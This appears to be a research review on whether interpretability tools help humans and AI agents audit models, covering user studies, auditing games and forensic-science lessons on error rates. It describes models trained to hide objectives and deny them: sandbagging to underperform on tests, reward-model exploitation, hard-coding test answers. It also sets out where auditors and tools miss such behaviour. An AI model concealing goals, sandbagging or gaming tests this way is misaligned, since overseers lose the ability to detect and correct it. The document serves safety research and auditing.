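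In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, assessed models that identify dog breeds. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. TCAV measures how strongly the prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen in advance. Influence functions pick out the training images that mattered most. The median ratings were:

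| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had no warning, each kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, from leaning towards deployment to the middle of the scale. Influence functions lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount, so they may just have made people more cautious. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody thinks to name, and these participants knew what to suspect.

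The same paper also reports technical tests without participants, which produced false alarms. Methods that highlight parts of an image often highlighted the planted signal even when the model did not use it. A reader looking for a hospital tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that a sound model relied on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on how well it can reveal an unknown spurious correlation, and argues that some explanations may be effective. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can contain enough information to distinguish a flawed model from a sound one while the people looking at it still fail to notice the difference.

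Researchers who report a null finding such as "found no sign of hidden goals" have usually had no warning of the specific fault to look for. They can name the general category they are worried about, but if training has produced an unexpected aim, nobody can describe it to them in advance. Adebayo and colleagues worked only with image models, and their participants rated readiness for deployment without the time or tools of a professional audit. Their result is still a reason to be careful with demonstrations in which a tool reveals a fault that its users already knew about.

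### Confident readers who are wrong

Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed that data scientists trusted their tools too much, but watching people use a tool does not show how they would have done without it. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared performance with and without interpretability tools in a pre-registered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. When participants had the tools, they spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

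The researchers attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A tidy chart may lead them to settle sooner. The result matters because the study tested people in the profession that such tools are made for, and measured overtrust by the harm it did rather than by what people said about their trust. It does not show that all interpretability tools do harm, since an auditor with several weeks and a duty to be suspicious may behave differently. But a developer cannot assume that giving a tool to skilled staff will do no harm.

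Experience may change how people use these tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious. These methods are good for learning about habits, but they don't show whether the cautious experts reached more correct conclusions.

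People who build a tool may be especially prone to overconfidence. Suh and colleagues conclude that domain experts can be "vastly overconfident" in their understanding of explanation methods they helped to create. Suh and colleagues base this on *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), an experiment on how well people can check formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a system must do. Siu is an author of both papers. Interpretability teams at AI companies often read the output of tools they built themselves, so their confidence in a reading is a poor substitute for a measured error rate.

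People's reports that they understand a model better do not establish that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and compared people's sense of understanding with their performance on tests, such as predicting what a model would do. Explanations had positive effects on the sense of understanding but mixed effects on the test results.

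### What people learn from the strongest examples

Most of these experiments tested explanations of single predictions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could understand individual internal units of image models, which is closer to the work in Anthropic's system cards. A unit is a small part of the network that responds to some feature of an image. Researchers commonly work out which feature by looking at the images that activate the unit most, much as they do with texts for SAE features.

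Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Over 1,900 online workers gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. When the reference images were natural photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time.

That was the easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic pictures generated by an algorithm to activate the unit. The reference images were the same as in the easy version, so what participants learned from them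 about the unit's most extreme responses did not carry over well to milder ones.

If SAE labels share this weakness, a label could be right about the texts that activate a feature most strongly but misleading about the feature's moderate activity in an ordinary transcript. This argument relies on an analogy that may not hold, because images differ from text and SAEs are designed to produce cleaner features than a network's own units. Researchers could easily test it by asking readers to predict a feature's activity on texts from the middle of its range as well as the top.

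Units in the most recent models were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet, a network almost a decade older. For every model, natural photographs also worked better as explanations than the more elaborate synthetic pictures.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing a dictionary of 16 million features, the size of the one built for GPT-4, would cost more than $50 million. Nobody is going to test every label on people at that price, but a safety team could test a random sample of the labels it relies on. Zimmermann and colleagues also released their data, partly so that others could develop automated measures that agree with human results.

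None of these experiments tested readers of SAE labels, attribution graphs or NLA explanations. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. User studies appeared in 11% of all the papers, but the survey does not break that figure down by topic, so it does not show how often work on the newer tools included them. For now, the older experiments suggest mistakes that readers of the newer tools might make, but they do not give an error rate for any of those tools.

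### When explanations help

Explanations have helped people in some experiments. The price formula made a model easier to predict, and TCAV helped people who knew what to look for. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles to estimate the average benefit on tasks where people sorted cases into categories.

People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did about 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone. Most of that gain came from the predictions. People with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the predictions alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the predictions.

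Even this advantage may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they followed a plan set in advance. The advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The low-risk studies are therefore consistent with a small benefit but do not clearly show one. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation, and the effect varied considerably between settings.

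The average is limited evidence about safety decisions, because Haag's studies measured whether people classified cases correctly with an AI's help, while an auditor uses explanations to reach a judgement about the AI itself. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies from 52 publications, suggests that this difference matters. It covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. The maps sometimes improved performance, but it was also "quite common" for them to have no effect or even make it worse. Benefits were more common when the task focused on the AI than when it focused on the image.

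This is mildly encouraging for auditing, where the task is always about the AI. It fits the result for the price formula, which helped people predict the model's output but did not improve their own price estimates. But Adebayo and colleagues also gave participants a task about the AI, and most of the explanations they tested did not enable people to reject a flawed model.

### Should the field stop inventing methods?

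In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize explainability researchers for developing methods before establishing what the methods are for and how to tell whether they work. They ask the field to prioritize foundations over new methods, but do not call for a pause. These foundations are precise definitions of what an explanation should achieve, the properties it must have, evaluation on a particular task with particular users, and a clear route from the explanation to some action. Moshkovitz and colleagues want human tests to measure whether explanations help people do the task better, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying.

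Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. Yet 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners sometimes like tools they misunderstand.

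One objection is that foundations often come later, as in deep learning, where engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone had a theory of why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could measure progress by the accuracy of predictions, and that explainability has no such measure. This is a good reply, but it makes a stronger case for measurement than for definitions. Reader studies with known answers would provide a measure even if researchers never agreed on what an explanation is.

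To make such measurement less expensive, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers first check that an automated score predicts how well people perform a specific task, and then use the score for that task. They accept that this could not fully replace tests on people, but it would improve on the usual practice of assuming that a more faithful or simpler explanation is also more useful.

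They direct their criticism mainly at methods presented as useful to stakeholders, not at research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exemption for scientific discovery, on the grounds that experts can check the discovered principles directly. Much interpretability research falls under these exemptions. For example, a scientist who uses an SAE to study how a model represents deception can test a hypothesis by changing the model's activations, and does not need to show that a release committee would understand the feature list.

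The exemption depends on what people claim for the work, so the same SAE can be exempt in one case and not in another. Once a developer cites an SAE search as a reason to release a model, the search has stakeholders, some of whom must rely on a conclusion they cannot check. The developer then needs evidence about the people who read the features as well as the features themselves.

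## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden problems in a model?

In an auditing game, researchers train a problem into a model and test whether auditors who do not know what it is can find it. The results provide evidence about the auditors as well as their tools. Interpretability tools have helped auditors find some planted problems but not others. In a large test on behaviour that nobody had planted, the tools did not improve auditors' performance. Most of the newer experiments use an AI agent as the auditor, so they do not directly show how well people would do.

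### How an auditing game works

1. Researchers choose a hidden behaviour or aim and train a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals.
2. They check that the model shows the behaviour. Often they also train it not to admit to the behaviour when someone asks.
3. Auditors receive the model, a set of tools and a limit on time or effort.
4. The auditors report what they think is wrong, and a judge who knows the answer decides whether they are right.
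5. The researchers run the game again with different tools. The difference in success rates is the uplift.

An auditing game is hard to repeat with people because, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out in *AuditBench* (2026), auditors who have learned the answer cannot play again. Games with human teams are therefore small and rarely isolate the effect of one tool.

### What human teams found

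In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated system that grades answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. Teams used SAEs alongside prompting and other techniques, so the result shows that people can succeed at such an audit but not how much the SAEs contributed.

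The successes may also have depended on unusual access to the training data. Anthropic says that in its earlier experiments with this game, interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real audit, such data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities by doing worse on tests than they could. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and gave some of them odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of similar size spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models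 and were confident that only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was sandbagging. After up to 80 more person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

The auditors had probes for deception and would have predicted somewhat better had they relied on them more. They did not trust the probes enough because the scores were hard to read, calibrate and validate. The probes also raised false alarms on some of the odd habits, which gave the auditors some reason for caution. Still, they gave too little weight to a tool that was partly right, whereas the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' studies trusted their tools too much. Without a measured error rate, the auditors had no good way to decide how much weight the probes deserved. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models are too few to establish one.

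### AuditBench: thousands of audits by an AI agent

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

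Each behaviour came in four versions. The researchers instilled it either with chat transcripts that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which came to 896 runs per set.

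With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, meaning it used only the audited model's inputs and outputs. An auxiliary AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two related black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. These were activation oracles, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what words an intermediate layer would predict. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

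| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Chat transcripts | Examples only | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Stricter method | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Chat transcripts | Stricter method | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

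Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. For example, one hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. In the model version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so an auditor who could use those black-box tools would have had little need to look inside the model.

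The scoring was generous, because an auditor with ten guesses still has to work out which one is right. The agent also knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and every model had one, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that has none. Even so, the agent usually failed on the hardest group, the models trained on chat transcripts with the stricter method, where its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

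These rates do not apply directly to a developer's audit. Anthropic's researchers spent several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6, far more effort than one run by a small model, and they had better tools. But AuditBench shows that the chance of finding a problem depends partly on how it entered the model, which a developer looking for an unknown problem does not know.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers examined the tools' output separately, but did not help the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

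One cause is that agents used the tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where they had the basic version of the text-continuation tool, they never used it. The assisted version, in which the auxiliary model wrote the openings, reliably exposed certain behaviours in the models trained on documents, but agents with the basic version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Noisy output also drew agents away from questions that would have worked. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. Over the whole benchmark, honesty steering cut the success rate to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri, an AI system that runs test conversations, had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions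 to test ideas from the summaries.

Finally, agents failed to turn good clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. A person who already knew the answer would probably find the feature list very informative.

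A demonstration by a tool's developers is therefore weak evidence that the tool will help others. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their SAEs and activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it. The gap was observed in one small AI model, and a more capable agent might have less trouble. But Taylor and colleagues' human team also failed to act on a useful signal, so humans can have the same problem.

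### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

NLAs, the tools that turn activations into prose, have more clearly helped auditors. Anthropic tested them on the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in its scoring system. This motive explained dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To succeed, an AI auditor had to identify the motive, not just list the habits.

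The auditor had no access to the training data that produced the motive, and the researchers had trained the NLAs only on general data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The NLAs made success at least four times as likely, but at least 85% of attempts still failed, so one unsuccessful attempt would be weak evidence that a model had no such motive. Repetition might help, since ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance, would include at least one success about 72% of the time. However, attempts on the same model with the same tool tend to fail for the same reasons, and the auditor would still need to recognise the one correct report among ten. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the result cautiously.

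### What happened with behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers had planted the problem in all of these games. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on unintended behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, has an AI agent look for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users. The agent then investigates the cause by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes.

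One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function multiplies a random fraction by a parameter named max, rounds down, and adds a parameter named min. When max is 10 and min is 2, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. But Gemma wrote that it returns values from 2 to 9.

Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else in the code, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had evidently relied on the names, treating "max" as the largest possible result, instead of working through the arithmetic.

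Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions for another AI agent, the predictor. The predictor reads the original transcript and learns how often the behaviour occurs. It then estimates the probability that a proposed edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate by 83 points, so the correct answer for that edit is yes. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

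Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. The table gives their scores on 1,294 questions about Gemma. A score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
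|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool, but the tools still did not improve scores.

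The predictors did use what the tools showed them. In one case, the NLA showed that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor corrected its answer. In another, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, but the user had not named one. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text at that point was about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the right answer.

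The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, an AI judge found that the explanations explicitly stated the cause in only three cases. Predictors tended to treat the missing connection as a sign that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

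An auditor who relies on a null finding reasons much as the CHIVE predictors did. When a cause did not appear in the tool's output, they became more confident that it was absent, and so they missed more real causes. Anthropic reasoned this way about the forbidden answer that Claude Mythos Preview retrieved, but it at least knew that its SAE could represent cheating. The CHIVE predictors usually had no evidence that the tool could show what they were looking for.

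### What the CHIVE result leaves open

The predictors could read the model's activations but could not change them or try new prompts. The correct answers came from editing prompts, so a predictor that could do the same would have run the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering because it would have come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore does not count against steering, which provided some of Anthropic's better evidence about test awareness.

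Karvonen and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proxy because it tests interpretability tools on questions that a prompt edit can settle without them. The tools matter most where no such edit exists, for example in deciding whether unspoken awareness of a test affected what a model did. The researchers consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable, but a tool might still be better at detecting a general state, such as suspicion of a test, than at linking one phrase to one mistake. The researchers also do not know the highest score possible for a predictor that cannot run the experiment.

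Another possible defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA paper. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the cause the NLA had suggested among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian, for example, Opus 4.5 included faulty training data among its first three guesses in six of ten attempts.

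This suggests that the NLA was not needed to think of those explanations. But the researchers wrote the descriptions after they knew the causes, which could have made the guesses easier. The test also covered only behaviour that someone had already noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help by flagging unusual transcripts in a large collection.

The information that CHIVE's predictors lacked may be in the activations but not reach the reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but monitors that read the NLA's explanations recovered little of it. Activation oracles did not close the gap. Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score guarantees that a monitor can tell a true account of the model from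 a false one.

If the information is in the model, better tools might extract it. Bazzani and Mossing extended NLAs to draw on several layers and positions at once. This and their other changes improved results on their auditing tests, one of which is to determine whether a hint misled the model. All their measures improved early in training, but some of the auditing scores got worse as training continued. A developer therefore cannot assume that training an NLA for longer makes it a better auditing tool.

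### Why planted problems may be easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted problems leave obvious traces. When researchers train a model intensively on one narrow behaviour, related concepts can appear in its activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with them. For example, if a model is keeping a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts that are active as it begins its reply and pick out any that do not appear in the conversation. This doesn't work for Gemma's mistake about the function, because two ordinary names already in the prompt caused it.

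Comparing CHIVE with auditing games cannot establish this explanation, because the tasks also differed. An auditor in a game searches a whole model for one strange trait, while a CHIVE predictor judges the effect of a single edit. The tools also had a mixed record on AuditBench, where all the problems were planted.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide more direct evidence, because they kept the behaviour the same and changed how the model learned it. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This made it unlikely that interpretability tools would work better on some models just because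 their quirks were stronger.

The differences were large. One method mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise. Activation oracles and steering usually revealed less about these models than about models that acquired the quirk in separate training afterwards.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models, called students, on the quirky models' outputs. With activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models but only 16.3% for the students, although the students showed the quirks at similar rates. One possible reason is that direct training often uses unnatural text, which leaves its own traces in the model. Students are trained only on the quirky models' ordinary responses, so they may not acquire those traces.

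Adding unrelated data to the training data does not always make quirks harder to detect. Minder and colleagues had found that it reliably did, but when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data, the accuracy of activation oracles fell substantially in two comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

The best results also tended to depend on comparing the quirky model with a version from before it learned the quirk. Developers auditing a new frontier model often can't make this comparison, because there may be no earlier version that differs only in the problem they are investigating.

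This experiment shows that two models can behave alike while one is much easier to interpret. When a developer cites success in an auditing game to support a finding of no hidden problems, that success is weaker evidence if all the planted problems came from one training method. The experiment does not show how much harder a natural problem would be to find, because its models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and none of the quirks was dangerous or arose naturally.

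### Do AI readers predict human readers?

AuditBench, CHIVE and the NLA game all measured whether tools helped AI systems. In a game similar to the NLA one, Marks and colleagues gave human teams a model that also had a hidden aim connected with its reward model. Three of the four teams found that aim, while the AI auditors with NLAs succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. But the two games differed in tools, time and access to training data, so the gap does not show that people are better auditors.

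In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) measured agreement between people and AI directly, though on a different task. Their system describes in plain words what a model learned to aim for during training, such as longer and more detailed answers. AI judges check that each description is clear enough for a reader to apply. To test whether people apply the descriptions in the same way, the researchers recruited 15 participants online and collected 400 judgements. Participants read a description, a scoring guide and some examples, then scored how well a model's response fitted the description.

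The correlation between human and AI scores was 0.497, so a straight-line prediction from the AI scores would account for about a quarter of the variation in the human scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that their automated check partly captures what people can interpret but could be improved. Some of the mismatch may have come from disagreement among the participants, which limits how closely even an ideal AI judge could match them.

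The figure is only loosely relevant to audits, because participants scored ordinary responses and did not read activations, features or NLA explanations. It also does not show whether a tool that helps AI readers would help people. A tool could help both equally or help only one of them, whether or not they agree on most individual cases.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to a reader study. Twenty people looked at examples of how a model's responses had changed during training and chose which of four descriptions fitted the change. The wrong options were plausible, since an AI model had written them after seeing the same responses. People were right 39.9% of the time with examples that the system had selected and 25.5% with random examples, where guessing would give 25%. The selected examples helped, but most answers were still wrong. The researchers did not give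 this task to AI readers, so the human uplift it measured cannot be compared with an AI figure.

The same tool can also affect AI readers very differently. In the CHIVE experiment, access to the same NLA lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 0.139 but Opus 4.8's by only 0.006. A developer that tested the NLA only with Opus would not have learned that it could seriously mislead another capable reader.

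## How did forensic science deal with expert methods that had not been tested?

Researchers have not yet measured how often people draw a wrong conclusion about a model from an NLA explanation or a list of SAE features. For most of the twentieth century, courts in the United States heard testimony from forensic examiners whose error rates had not been measured either. An examiner compared a fingerprint, a bite mark or a fired bullet with a sample linked to a suspect, then told the jury whether the two had the same source. Judges generally accepted this testimony because the examiners had training and long experience. When scientists began to measure error rates, they found that fingerprint comparison was fairly reliable and bite-mark comparison was not, although practitioners of both had been confident.

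### Decades of trust in experience

In 1923, in *Frye v. United States*, a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field. The court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had not accepted the device. The test is much easier to pass if a court treats a method's practitioners as the relevant field, since fingerprint examiners, for example, already accept fingerprint comparison.

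Some examiners claimed to be almost infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in every 11 million cases, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The public seems to have believed such claims. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors guessed that a qualified examiner would wrongly match fingerprints once in 5.5 million comparisons and bite marks once in a million.

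DNA analysis exposed the problem because it provided an independent check on cases that courts had already decided. In 2002, the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 hair comparisons in which its laboratory had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In nine (11%), the hairs came from different people. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 convicted people, and roughly half of their cases had involved untested forensic methods or invalid claims of accuracy. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched his. DNA tests later showed that one of the 13 hairs came from a dog and that none was Tribble's.

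Courts at first hailed DNA analysis as infallible, although laboratories had no consistent rule for deciding when two patterns matched. After a New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, scientists from inside and outside forensics worked together to develop reliable procedures. The exclusion probably improved the method more than another decade of acceptance would have.

Congress then commissioned a review of the whole field. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". It attributed the problem to the system as a whole rather than to a few bad analysts. The FBI responded by testing fingerprint examiners, and the government set up two bodies to improve standards. There was still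 no agreement on what evidence a method needed or which methods had it, so PCAST set out to answer both questions.

### PCAST's two kinds of validity

PCAST separates the validity of a method from the validity of its use in a particular case.

- Foundational validity means that empirical studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result.
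- Validity as applied means that the examiner applied the method reliably in the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can do so, and must make the procedures, results and notes available for others to review. They must also claim no more certainty than the studies support.

More than one group has to carry out the studies, under conditions similar to those examiners will work in when they use the method. PCAST gives the example of a method that wrongly declares a match in 1 in 50 cases. An expert who uses it should report that figure and not imply that their own result is more certain.

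The type of study needed depends on how much judgement the method requires. An objective method has steps defined precisely enough for a machine, or a person using little judgement, to carry out. Researchers can test each step separately, as they have for the analysis of DNA from a single person. A subjective method depends on human judgement, for example about which ridges in a smudged fingerprint are worth comparing. Nobody can inspect each step of an examiner's reasoning, so PCAST requires researchers to test the method as a whole by checking examiners' answers.

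Under this scheme, a probe with a fixed threshold is close to an objective method, at least until someone has to interpret a flag. Reading an NLA's paragraphs and deciding whether they indicate a concealed aim is a subjective method, and a high reconstruction score would be evidence for only one of its steps.

PCAST insists that experience, certification, professional codes and consensus among practitioners cannot substitute for error rates. The basic problem is that examiners seldom learn the true answer in ordinary cases. An examiner who has worked on a thousand cases may know the verdicts, but some of those verdicts resulted from the examiner's own testimony. Agreement among many such examiners doesn't help much, because none of them has learned how often they were right.

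### Black-box studies

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose source the researchers know and score the answers, without asking how the examiners reached them. The procedure is simple:

1. Researchers prepare pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources.
2. Many examiners judge many pairs without knowing the answers.
3. For each pair, the examiner reports a match, an exclusion (meaning different sources) or "inconclusive".
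4. Researchers count the false positives, where examiners matched samples from different sources, and the false negatives, where they excluded samples from the same source.

PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprints and one of firearms. It calculated false-positive rates from pairs with different sources, leaving out inconclusive answers.

| Study | False positives among conclusive answers | Best estimate | Upper bound |
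|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The error rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of about 25. One reason may be that 35 of the 42 errors in the Miami-Dade study looked like clerical mistakes, such as writing down the wrong finger. Without them, that study's rate falls to 1 in 137. But a clerical mistake can also send the wrong person to prison, so leaving them out is hard to justify unless laboratories can show that they catch such mistakes in real cases.

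PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, though it expected the error rate to surprise jurors. It did not accept firearm comparison, because there was only one suitable study, which could not show that its result was reproducible and had not appeared in a scientific journal. PCAST found no suitable black-box studies of bite-mark comparison. The existing studies typically showed false-positive rates above 10%, and examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST advised against spending much money on trying to make the method valid. It also found no suitable studies of whether examiners can link a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

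Many earlier firearm studies had reported far lower error rates, and PCAST thought many of those rates were too low by a factor of at least 100. One flaw was a closed-set design, in which the true source of every questioned sample is among the known samples. An examiner can get the right answer by choosing the closest candidate, even when the resemblance would be too weak to support a match in a real case. AuditBench has a related weakness because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

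### From a sample to an upper bound

The upper bounds in the table allow for luck. Suppose that a reader makes no errors in n independent trials. If the reader's true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 18% after 15 trials without an error, about 5% after 59, and 1% after 299. For larger samples, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

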